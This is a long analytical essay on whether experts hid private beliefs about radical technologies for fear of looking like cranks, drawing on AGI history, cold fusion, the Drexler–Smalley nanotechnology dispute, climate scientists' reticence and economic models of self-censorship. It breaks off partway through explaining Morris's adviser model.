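# Why scholars were slow to take transformative technology seriously, and what being caught unprepared costs

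## The claim, and the separate claims inside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Shane Legg, a New Zealand machine learning researcher, helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s, when, by his account, anyone who talked about AGI belonged to the "lunatic fringe". On *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he used the same phrase about the years around 2010 to 2012, and recalled people in the field rolling their eyes and walking away from him more than once. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. Within a generation, AGI had gone from a dismissed idea to the stated goal of the largest AI companies. In May 2026, in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis predicted that AGI would arrive around 2030, possibly in 2029.

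Stories like Legg's contribute to a general argument that scientists and strategists take radical possibilities seriously in private but avoid discussing them in public, for fear of looking like cranks, and that societies are unprepared as a result. Several writers have made parts of this argument. The parts need different kinds of evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

A transformative technology is one that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI need not be transformative straight away. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg describes a "minimal AGI" that can do the cognitive things people typically can. He says it would not necessarily revolutionise the world, because the typical person does not have Einstein's abilities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of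 a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes futures in which people survive but civilisation never recovers. The private-public gap is the difference between what people believe about a technology and what they will say about it under their own names. A professor may understate her beliefs, for example, and a founder raising money may exaggerate.

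### Who has made the argument

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted the failed predictions of competent people into two classes. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but makes no allowance for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies, which the spectroscope later made possible. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected to harness its energy,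 but the first chain reaction ran in Chicago five years after his death. Clarke thought Rutherford had not allowed for a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start.

In an earlier chapter, reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), Clarke called the failure of nerve the more common of the two, and a moral failing more than an intellectual one. Critics like Newcomb, he wrote, "could not believe the truth even when it had been spelled out". That makes them sincere doubters, if culpable ones, so Clarke's charge differs from the general argument's charge of cowardice, which would require Newcomb to have secretly believed in aeroplanes and kept quiet. Clarke came closer to a point about reputation in 1964, in a passage quoted in *Arthur C Clarke and the futurist's inflection point* (2018). He said that a prophet who described the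 future exactly would sound so far-fetched that everybody would laugh, while one who sounded reasonable would look absurdly conservative within fifty years. A forecaster who wants respect from living colleagues therefore has an obvious reason to sound reasonable.

In August 2012 Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for papers on "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction", and extinction came last. *Endgame Philosophy* gives the figures as about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* mocked a similar comparison of his, which also included snowboarding, on the ground that someone will devote a career to any topic that exists. That explains the beetle papers but not why there are so few on extinction. A stronger objection is that a paper on nuclear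 winter or engineered pandemics may never contain the words "human extinction", whereas an entomologist who studies dung beetles can hardly avoid writing "dung beetle". So the count probably exaggerates the neglect, though the search would have to have missed a great many papers to account for a gap that large.

The count also doesn't show why the field is small, and Bostrom supports the general argument less than he may seem to. He lists many barriers to studying and reducing existential risk, but fear of ridicule is not among them. He says the problem crosses disciplines and does not suit standard research methods, and that people find it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity. Safety is also a global public good, so whoever provides it gets little of the benefit. He adds that many of the key concepts were new, and that before 1945 people arguably had no influence over any existential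 risks, supernatural ones aside. All of these reasons could keep a field small even if nobody in it was hiding a belief.

The philosopher of science Huw Price focuses on reputation. He founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees in spring 2012 that people thought some of the issues they wanted to study were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. The founders planned to lend these subjects the good name of Cambridge for long enough to learn which deserved attention and which could safely be ignored. Price calls the worst cases a "reputation trap", a subject so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses credit too. He worries about false negatives, which here are real warnings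 that get dismissed. He grants that science usually sorts good unconventional ideas from bad ones eventually, but when the idea is a warning of catastrophe, "eventually" may be too late.

Two writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, have made this argument most forcefully about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who notice early signs of danger often do nothing because they fear looking foolish. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urges people who work on AI policy to say plainly what they believe. He mentions members of Congress who praise his and Yudkowsky's book in private but will not endorse it in public. Soares also thinks a watered-down warning can do harm, because listeners can tell when a speaker is holding something back.

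### Four claims

Put together, these writers' points make an argument with four steps:

1. Some experts privately take the possibility seriously.
2. They hold back in public because they fear for their reputations.
3. Their silence delays preparation.
4. The delay costs more than open discussion would have cost.

Even if some experts privately take transformative technology seriously, they may keep quiet for reasons other than the fear of looking like a crank. Perhaps nobody asks them, their employer forbids them to speak, or no journal editor in their discipline would know how to handle the paper.

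Suppose next that fear does keep scholars quiet. Whether their silence delays anything depends on who would have listened, since a government can ignore even a hundred signatures. It also depends on lead time, which is how long a defence, law or institution takes to put in place once work starts. If a defence takes two years to build and the danger is ten years away, the defence can still be ready in time after five years of silence. If it takes fifteen years, it will be late even if work starts now, and each year of silence can make it a year later.

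Whether being unprepared does more harm than open discussion is another separate question, because open discussion carries its own risks. Bostrom himself warns that governments could use speculative talk of catastrophe to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk overall. Price concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated by later work. If, purely for illustration, one warning in a hundred is real and nobody can tell in advance which, examining all hundred is worthwhile only if it prevents a harm greater than the burden of all the examinations. That would easily be true if the real warning concerned a threat to millions of lives, but the stakes of many unconventional ideas are too low.

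The later steps also don't depend on the earlier ones. Experts who doubt a technology and say so honestly can delay preparation as much as experts who believe in it and hide their belief, so a society's lack of preparation doesn't prove that anyone concealed anything. Protection or anonymity is a remedy for experts who are afraid to say what they believe, but it wouldn't help honest doubters, who need better evidence.

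### The rival explanation

Perhaps most experts said little about these possibilities because they sincerely judged them remote. In AI, anyone who trained with the field's history in view had reason to discount the next promise. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the field which says that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Computers did come to beat the best human players, but for years afterwards they could do little else of the kind. Around 1970, Clarke told an audience at the California Institute of Technology that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001. A listener who ignored this prediction lost nothing by it for thirty years. Clarke's catalogue of failed sceptics leaves out the sceptics who were right, so it cannot show how often scepticism fails.

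Legg is the main source for the claim about stigma, but he now explains much of the neglect without referring to fear of colleagues. He told Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that too few academics take AGI seriously. He said that most stories that something enormous is about to happen come to nothing, so ignoring them is usually a sound rule. He added that experts like to feel their own subject is deep and special, and that many of them judge AI by something they tried a year earlier.

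Legg's recollections of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, also suggest that their doubt was sincere. Legg had long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and he told TIME in 2023 that both men "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction". That year both changed their minds and began to expect human-level AI within five to twenty years. If they had secretly agreed with him before then, they hid it even from the person most likely to welcome it. This evidence is second-hand, but Legg has no obvious motive to make his critics look sincere.

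There are also signs that the stigma was patchier than "lunatic fringe" suggests. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence* that he helped to organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, at a time when AGI was a controversial topic. Researchers could evidently discuss it there. And doubt outlived much of the embarrassment. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the methods then in use unlikely to lead to AGI, according to a New York Times report that *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?* quotes. By that date AGI was a commercial goal, and fear of mentioning it is a poor explanation for such an answer. (The question was about existing methods, though. A respondent could doubt those and still expect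 AGI soon from new ones.)

### Telling the two apart

Fear and sincere doubt both produce silence, and many anecdotes fit either explanation. Legg says some of the people who once walked away from him later applied for jobs at DeepMind. They may have been interested all along, changed their minds, or just wanted a good job. Soares describes the same difficulty with SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed. A friend who helped draft it concluded that a milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid about the danger. He admits that what happened doesn't show which of them was right.

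The most direct test compares anonymous answers with signed ones. Researchers could split the membership of one scientific society at random, ask both halves for the probability of AGI within twenty years, and publish names beside the answers of one half only. If fear for reputation holds people back, the anonymous half should give higher probabilities. If the two halves give similar answers, the doubt is probably real. The test works only if respondents trust the promise of anonymity. Its result also holds only for its date, because people may later find it as awkward to admit doubt as they once found it to admit belief.

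How experts act is also evidence of what they believe. In 2003 Legg went back to university for a doctorate because he took his own forecast seriously. An expert who scoffs at a forecast in public but rearranges a career or a pension around it is a hidden believer, and for older cases private letters can provide similar evidence. If reputation is the obstacle, people should also speak more freely once they have tenure or a major prize. Comparing the same person before and after is better than comparing old colleagues with young ones, since age may change what people believe as well as what they dare to say. Clarke thought age did affect belief, and his "First Law" holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong.

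The timing of scholars' changes of mind is harder to interpret. Sincere doubters should change their views when new results appear. Scholars who already believed but were afraid to say so should speak up after someone eminent does. In 2023, new results appeared and someone eminent spoke up within months of each other.

Most of these tests would miss the effect of stigma if a subject were so disreputable that able people never looked into it. Knowing little about the subject, they would sincerely doubt it, so their anonymous answers would match their signed ones, and their careers would match both. To detect this, researchers would have to ask survey respondents how much they had read about the subject and why they had not read more.

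## How a subject becomes dangerous to a scientist's reputation

Huw Price proposed the idea of the reputation trap to explain how a subject becomes too disreputable for able people to look into, and why it stays that way. He developed it from the case of cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei, which fuse in the sun at very high temperatures, can also fuse at or near room temperature.

A subject becomes disreputable in stages. Someone makes a striking claim, often too early and too loudly, and other laboratories fail to confirm it. Critics start calling the whole subject "pseudoscience" or "pathological science". Editors stop sending its papers to reviewers and funders stop considering its proposals, because anyone who takes an interest in the subject seems to share its faults. A few researchers carry on and sometimes report positive results, but they publish in obscure places under the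 subject's discredited name, so outsiders don't read them. Years later, someone who wonders whether the subject had merit looks for good papers in good journals, finds hardly any, and concludes that the critics were right.

Price calls the sceptics' reasoning circular. They ignore new results because they consider the field a pseudoscience, and they consider it one because attempts to repeat the original experiment failed decades ago. But a failure to replicate is always provisional, so a careful new result that appears to overturn it should be interesting.

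Much of what the sceptics do is reasonable, though, and less of their reasoning is circular than Price suggests. Suppose a physicist gives cold fusion one chance in 10,000, then hears of a positive result that would be ten times as likely if the effect were real as if it were not. She should raise her estimate to about one in 1,000 and go on disbelieving, which is not circular. But she would be wrong to count the lack of papers in leading journals against the effect if editors would have rejected them whether or not it was real. She would also be wrong to refuse to look at any new result, because the early failures would then settle the question permanently.

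### Cold fusion in 1989

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had passed a current through cells of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to force the deuterium into a palladium electrode. Some cells gave off bursts of heat that lasted for days. Fleischmann and Pons thought the heat was too great to come from any chemical reaction, and proposed that deuterium nuclei were fusing.

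Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, the chemists who claimed to have achieved cold fusion, brought some of their trouble on themselves. Even Jonah Messinger, a supporter whose team has a US government grant for this research, admits this in the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*. He recounts that the pair agreed to publish jointly with a rival, Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, but went to the press eight days later. Their manuscript showed a gamma-ray peak at the wrong energy for fusion. After someone pointed this out at a seminar, the peak moved to the right energy before publication, and later moved back. Their claim also faced a physical objection, because ordinary fusion at the claimed rate would have released enough neutrons to kill them both.

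On 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference, the American Physical Society met in Baltimore, and eight of the nine main speakers declared the field dead. In November, a Department of Energy panel opposed any special funding but favoured modest support for carefully focused experiments. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) emphasise the recommendation for modest support, which most people forgot, in *Gatekeeping*. They call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased, and two of the three work on the grant-funded team.

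Their best point is about the failed replications. Hardly anyone who tried the experiment in 1989 had full instructions for it. Fleischmann and Pons reportedly said that only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes gave excess heat, while a well-known failed attempt at MIT tested a single electrode. Even if the effect were real, one electrode would show nothing 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Ten electrodes would all fail between 11 and 35 per cent of the time, so a single negative result is weak evidence, but the evidence gets much stronger as negative results accumulate. At least one of the negative studies that *Nature* published used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment. The Department of Energy's panel also recognised that when an effect comes and goes for unknown reasons, its supporters can explain away any experiment that fails to find it.

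Experimenters could have answered most of the early criticism of cold fusion. In April 1989 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, complained of missing details and control experiments, and Fleischmann and Pons could have responded by running the controls. A year later Maddox's colleague David Lindley wondered in the same journal whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner, a kind of criticism that no experiment could have answered. According to Melinda Baldwin's history of *Nature*, which Messinger and colleagues quote, newspapers and magazines treated the journal's scepticism as proof that scientists were rejecting the claim.

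### Life in the trap

In August 1989 Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, sent *Physical Review Letters* a paper on cold fusion that offered a hypothesis and suggested experiments to test it. By his account, the reviewers ignored the experiments and complained that he had not proved his assumptions. He wrote that he had expected difficulty but not "contempt", and he resigned from the American Physical Society. His paper was at least reviewed. In 2015 two senior Swedish physicists, Rickard Lundin and Hans Lidgren, reported that a plasma physics journal had declined to send their paper for review, and that a preprint archive, which doesn't review papers, had also refused it. Price gives this as an example of the trap, but it is an awkward one because the paper set out to explain the results of an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, whose claims were later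 discredited. The editors may have been right about the paper, but they couldn't have known that without a review.

A shunned field can also come to deserve a bad reputation that it did not fully deserve at first. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, described in 1994 how cold fusion papers no longer got the criticism that journals normally provide. Researchers who felt besieged were also reluctant to criticise one another, for fear of helping their opponents. Under these conditions, he wrote, "crackpots flourish".

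Successful research can leave a subject's reputation just as bad if researchers give the work a different name, because people then associate the old name only with failures. When a NASA team reported fusion inside a metal lattice in 2020, one of its physicists, Lawrence Forsley, said that what they had done "was not cold fusion", though he had long been a significant member of the cold fusion community.

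Price met scientists who forecast technology for a very large national enterprise, apparently a British one. They could not persuade it to list cold fusion as a technology of possible strategic interest, even at low probability. The refusal is worrying for preparedness, because such a list is meant to include unlikely but important possibilities. But Price names neither the scientists nor the organisation, which may have had better reasons than embarrassment for refusing. The stigma also didn't stop every agency. The US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a forecast about the field in 2009, which became public years later through a freedom of information request.

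The Department of Energy reviewed the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions a second time in 2004. A third of its eighteen reviewers found the evidence at least somewhat convincing, and nearly all of them thought funding agencies should consider good individual proposals. According to Messinger, the department then funded none until 2023. The trap would explain that, but so would a shortage of good proposals or the doubts of the other two-thirds of the reviewers.

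### Google's search and Price's bets

Google began to fund a new investigation of cold fusion in 2015. It spent about $10 million on some twelve projects with thirty researchers, and the public learned of it only when *Nature* published the results in 2019. The teams found no excess heat that lacked an ordinary explanation. *Google funds cold fusion research* gave the sceptics' summary: "No cold fusion (still)". The teams also said they had failed to create the conditions in the metal that supporters think necessary, and that the debunking of 1989 might therefore have been premature.

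Messinger and colleagues object that Google's teams repeated the mistake of 1989 by calling their experiments replications when nobody had written down the original procedure in enough detail to repeat it. They may be right, but without that procedure the original experiment is weak evidence, and supporters cannot keep citing it while dismissing every failure to reproduce it.

Meanwhile, several critics had bet Price, at long odds, that neither Rossi nor Robert Godes, another cold fusion developer, would within three years produce fairly convincing evidence of a device that generated substantial excess heat. "Fairly convincing" meant more likely than not. Rossi sued his American backers for refusing to pay him an $89 million success fee, then withdrew the case in a settlement. By March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not met the bet's standard, and saw evidence of dishonesty in how he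 had treated those backers. He still thought it much more likely than not that Godes's company, Brillouin Energy in Berkeley, had what it claimed. In mid-2019 three judges, all physicists, ruled against Price on both developers. Price says the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention, given what was at stake.

The losses have some bearing on Price's argument, because he urges sceptics to defer to people who have looked closely. He had followed the field for almost eight years, had met Rossi and corresponded with Brillouin's independent tester, and was still overconfident. In January 2022 he thought it at least 80 per cent likely that a Japanese company, Clean Planet, had devices producing heat that chemistry could not explain. The Japanese business press was then reporting that a boiler based on them would be on sale in 2023. Four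 years later, Messinger and colleagues, including Price, still described a working prototype reactor as something that Clean Planet or another group might one day release.

In an earlier and friendlier wager, in 2011, a physicist friend bet Price a dinner over which of two improbable claims was more likely to be true. The friend chose a respected team's report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, because of who had made it. Price chose Rossi's reactor, because he thought it conflicted less with known physics. Both claims were false. By the following year the team had traced the neutrino result to a loose optical connection, but investors and scientists were still arguing over Rossi five years later. The team's good reputation had brought its claim the kind of scrutiny that finds such errors quickly.

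Some critics had said from the start that a trap wasn't needed to explain their attitude. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) accepts Price's point that one or two failed replications settle nothing, but argues that there have been enough failures, together with the theoretical objections, to justify dismissing cold fusion. That reads like sincere doubt. It was also a reply to an essay in which Price cited Rossi's results as encouraging, and the sceptics were right about Rossi.

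### What the later grants found

The US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E, held a workshop on the subject in 2021. Its organisers said the field needed convincing evidence to get adequate money, but needed adequate money to produce that evidence. In 2023 the agency announced about $10 million for eight projects. It asked applicants to focus on detecting particles, because measurements of excess heat are easy to get wrong and don't show that anything nuclear has happened. The European Union had already committed nearly €10 million to two projects, one of which cited Google's programme in its public description, even though Google had found nothing.

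In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette, who had led Google's published study, reported modest results from a bench-top device at the University of British Columbia that fires deuterium into palladium. Packing more deuterium into the metal by electrochemistry raised the fusion rate by about 15 per cent, but Shavit notes in *Thunderbird Reactor* that the device comes nowhere near producing useful power.

A stranger finding came in July 2026 from an ARPA-E-funded team at the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They loaded thin foils of palladium and titanium with deuterium, fired a beam of deuterium ions at them, and counted the protons and neutrons that came out. The fusion rate levelled out as the beam's energy fell, although theory predicts a steep drop. At the lowest energies, some samples fused at roughly a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros) times the rate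 expected of bare nuclei, according to Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion, materials matter* (2026). The expected rate is so close to zero that even this multiple is tiny. In Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, team member Jeremy Munday stresses that the rate is far too small for energy production and suggests compact neutron sources as a possible use.

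Konrad Czerski's Polish group saw the plateau first, in zirconium. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (Czerski, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports it in titanium and palladium as well. The group disagrees with the American team about the cause. The Americans think that electrons in the foil's damaged surface layer partly shield the nuclei from each other's positive charge, which lets them get closer. Czerski's group thinks that each incoming ion briefly heats a tiny region of metal, often past its melting point, and that deuterium already inside moves about and fuses there. They point out that protons from the plateau emerge with the same energy whatever the beam's energy, as if they came from nuclei almost at rest. This is an ordinary scientific disagreement, and neither group has dismissed the other as cranks.

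None of this shows that the 1989 claim was right. An ion in a beam of 2,000 electronvolts has roughly the energy of a particle in a gas at 20 million degrees, and the experiments produce no useful heat. But if Czerski is right, some nuclei in these metals fuse at ordinary thermal energies, although it takes a beam to start the process, and that is much closer to what physicists ruled out in 1989.

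How much the stigma delayed these findings is harder to judge. Messinger and colleagues think it highly probable that the early critics dismissed some interesting science, and the 2026 results support that view. But Physics World mentions that physicists have studied how electrons in metals help nuclei to fuse since the 1990s, so a respectable neighbouring field continued while cold fusion was shunned. The label probably kept people and money away from a wider area than the failed claim itself, but no one has shown that it deprived the world of a source of energy.

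### Drexler and Smalley

Unlike cold fusion, where the trouble started with an experiment, molecular nanotechnology started as designs that nobody could yet test. It also shared its name with a much larger field whose researchers wanted government money.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in a 1981 paper and in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that machines the size of large molecules could build things by guiding chemical reactions to exact positions. He called these machines assemblers. If they could copy themselves, manufacturing would become extremely cheap. If they escaped control, they might in principle consume living things to make more copies, a danger he named "gray goo". His far more technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) is full of calculations about how such machines might work. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the gray goo scenario to a wide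 audience in a *Wired* article. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative three months earlier, and most of the scientists it would pay worked on small-scale materials, chemistry and electronics.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, was one of the initiative's leading advocates. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections to assemblers. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the place where a bond forms, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control it, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because the atoms they held would bond to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would bring whole reactive molecules together in fixed positions. He also argued that ribosomes in living cells already show that molecular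 machines can build to a plan.

Smalley and Drexler debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley focused on the comparison with biology. He said that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where many materials cannot be made, and asked what kind of chemistry Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that his proposed machines would position molecules without relying on water or enzymes. Smalley thought this brought back the original problem, since pushing two molecules together doesn't ensure the desired reaction. In his closing remarks he changed the subject and wrote that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children".

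The arguments about fingers and water are technical objections that chemists can test, and Smalley could have made them without caring about anyone's image. The British physicist Richard Jones later made a different technical case in *Soft Machines* (2004), arguing that constant thermal jostling and sticky surfaces make rigid little machines a poor design at that scale, and that this is why living cells use soft ones. Smalley's remark about children concerns what the public will think of nanotechnology and has no bearing on whether an assembler would work. He probably held both concerns sincerely.

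The funded field's behaviour is more suggestive. An early version of the US nanotechnology bill of 2003 called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used in which molecules arrange themselves. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Wired* in 2004 that the field's promoters feared regulation and thought it safest to have the dangerous kind of nanotechnology declared impossible. Lessig was inferring a motive, and legislators may have just believed Smalley. But people who were confident that molecular manufacturing was impossible would have had little reason to fear a study of it.

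When a National Research Council committee reported in 2006, it considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing anyway. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. This verdict was less favorable than Drexler wanted, but much less negative than Smalley's. By then, Drexler had tried to separate his proposal from its most damaging image, that of free-roaming machines that copied themselves. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need such machines.

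### How scientists draw the line

In 2011, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin studied the Drexler–Smalley exchange as a case of boundary work. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced that term in 1983 for the ways scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities, usually to win authority or resources, shut out rivals or protect their independence.

Gieryn's main example was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures promoting science. Tyndall described science as practical and tied to observable facts when he was competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers and craftsmen. Neither description was false, but each time he chose the one that excluded his rivals from science. Gieryn also described the phrenologists of Edinburgh, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Their leading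 advocate, George Combe, failed to win the university's chair of logic in 1836, after opponents argued that phrenology wasn't a science.

If the line moves, no fixed set of good habits can guarantee a researcher a place inside it. Jones, the rival whom Fleischmann and Pons had upset, seems to be an example. He made more modest claims than they did and published them in *Nature*, yet his work failed to keep the subject respectable, and Messinger and colleagues wonder why. Part of the answer may be that even his claims implied a fusion rate enormously higher than theory allowed. Boundary work can also put the line in a sensible place, as it did with phrenology. A subject may deserve to be excluded even if its critics had an interest in excluding it.

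Any unusual idea, reputable or not, faces a milder obstacle. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and assigned reviewers to proposals at random, so that enthusiasts could not pick the proposals they liked. Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 of the 150 medical proposals. The researchers measured novelty by counting how often a proposal combined keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. They reported in 2016 that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Proposals close to a reviewer's own expertise also got lower scores, which suggests that reviewers see more faults in what they know well.

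The novel proposals may have been worse. The experiment could not show what every proposal would have produced, and there is often a reason a combination of ideas has not been tried. There is also evidence that journals favor novel work. In 2022, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, again including Lakhani, reported on more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth.

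Both findings can be true, because journal reviewers see finished results, while grant reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work and may mark it down for the uncertainty. This hurts a subject like cold fusion, which needs grants before it can produce results worth publishing. However, both studies looked at unfamiliar ideas in respectable subjects, so they did not measure stigma. A disreputable subject presumably fares worse, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on one.

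### Restraint inside respectable subjects

Scientists can also hold back when their subject is respectable and only their conclusion is alarming. James Hansen, then NASA's best-known climate scientist, called this "scientific reticence" in a 2007 paper on sea levels. He believed that the ice sheets could break up fast enough to raise the sea by metres within a century, and that many colleagues were more worried in conversation than in print. He argued that journals more readily accept papers that don't go too far and carry plenty of caveats. After he and his co-authors published a prominent warning about global warming in 1981, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund their research. In his experience, scientists who played down the danger did better with funders.

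Hansen offered recollection and argument but no measurements. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer compared climate scientists' past predictions with what later happened. They found that major assessments had underestimated several important changes, including the rise in sea level, more often than they had overestimated them. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to professional values such as restraint and moderation. A scientist who has absorbed those values may feel that a dramatic conclusion needs stronger evidence than a dull one, and lean towards the lower figure without being afraid of anyone.

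Low predictions can also come from honest ignorance. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its numerical range for sea-level rise, because it judged the process too poorly understood to put a number on. The panel explained this in the report, but a reader who took only the number would have come away with too low a figure.

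## When saying what you believe costs credibility: the formal models

James Hansen thought climate scientists held back partly because journals and funders rewarded caution. Economists have shown that an honest expert who gets no such reward and has no wish to be liked can still have a reason to hold back if she wants people to listen to her next time.

Suppose that one in five of the people who talk about a new technology is an enthusiast who always says "it is coming soon". The rest are sober, and half of them have seen evidence that the technology is coming soon. Listeners can tell the two kinds apart only by what they say. If all the sober speakers are frank, 20 per cent of all speakers say "soon" out of enthusiasm and 40 per cent because of evidence, so the probability that a person who says "soon" is an enthusiast is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If half of the sober people with evidence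 keep quiet, the probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or one half. If all of them keep quiet, everyone who says "soon" is an enthusiast.

| Sober people with evidence who keep quiet | Chance that someone who says "soon" is an enthusiast | Chance that someone who doesn't say "soon" has seen evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3 | 0 |
| Half | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| All | Certain | 1 in 2 |

Each sober person who keeps quiet makes speaking more damaging to the credibility of the others. Silence also becomes harder to interpret. If everyone is frank, a person who doesn't say "soon" has seen no evidence, but if all the sober people keep quiet, half of them have seen it. Only the enthusiasts then say "soon", so listeners know exactly who they are but learn nothing about the technology.

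The arithmetic doesn't explain why the first sober person would stop saying "soon." But even when everyone says what they believe, saying "soon" raises a listener's suspicion from one in five to one in three, and the people who mind that most will probably stop first.

### Loury on self-censorship

The economist Glenn Loury explained how this kind of silence sustains itself in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994). He assumes that the people most faithful to a community's values are mostly those who most want to stay in good standing, and that the community shuns anyone who speaks offensively. Someone who speaks offensively anyway is therefore less likely than average to share the values. Listeners are right to draw this conclusion, which is why the custom is so hard to break. The resulting silence is close to what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is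 misstating one's views in public because of social pressure.

Loury's main example is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help end it. Loury supposes that the most committed of them gave in first, because they most disliked looking like enemies of the cause. In his account, open resistance was then increasingly left to people with little record of opposing racism, until resisting became an accurate sign of not caring. Loury offers this as a plausible reconstruction, without data, and names several well-known liberals who did object in public.

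Loury also argues that disclaimers don't work. Nobody believes a speaker who begins "some of my best friends are...", because the people who need to say it are the ones under suspicion. A physicist who begins "I'm no crank, but" has the same problem. In a later lecture, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury says an unguarded speaker risks "not only being refuted but being classified".

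His first assumption may not hold in science. If the scientists most devoted to the truth care least about their colleagues' approval, an unpopular statement could be a sign of integrity. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the "incorrect" side to improve their reputations.

### Morris's honest adviser

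Stephen Morris, an economist then at Yale, turned Loury's idea into a mathematical model and took out the fear of ostracism. In *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser tells a decision maker that a possibility is "real" or "not real", when both are equally likely at the outset. Her evidence is correct with probability γ, which is more than a half but less than 1, and she can't prove what she saw. With probability λ she is honest, meaning she wants exactly what the decision maker wants. Otherwise she is biased and wants as much action as possible, whatever the truth.

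The decision maker then chooses how much to do. His loss is the square of the gap between his action and the truth (1 if the possibility is real, 0 if not), so his best action equals the probability he assigns to the possibility being real. Afterwards he learns the truth and revises his opinion of the adviser, and the two face a new question.

The model is easiest to solve from the last round, when the adviser no longer has a reason to protect her reputation. An honest adviser then reports her evidence, and a biased one says "real". On hearing "real", the decision maker puts the probability of "real" at (1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ). Suppose the evidence is right three times in four (γ = 0.75) and he starts at 50 per cent. If he is certain that the adviser is honest (λ = 1), her report raises his estimate to 75 per cent. If he is 80 per cent sure, it rises to 67 per cent, and if he is 50 per cent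 sure, only to 58. So even an adviser who doesn't value reputation for its own sake wants a good one, because it gives her influence over later decisions.

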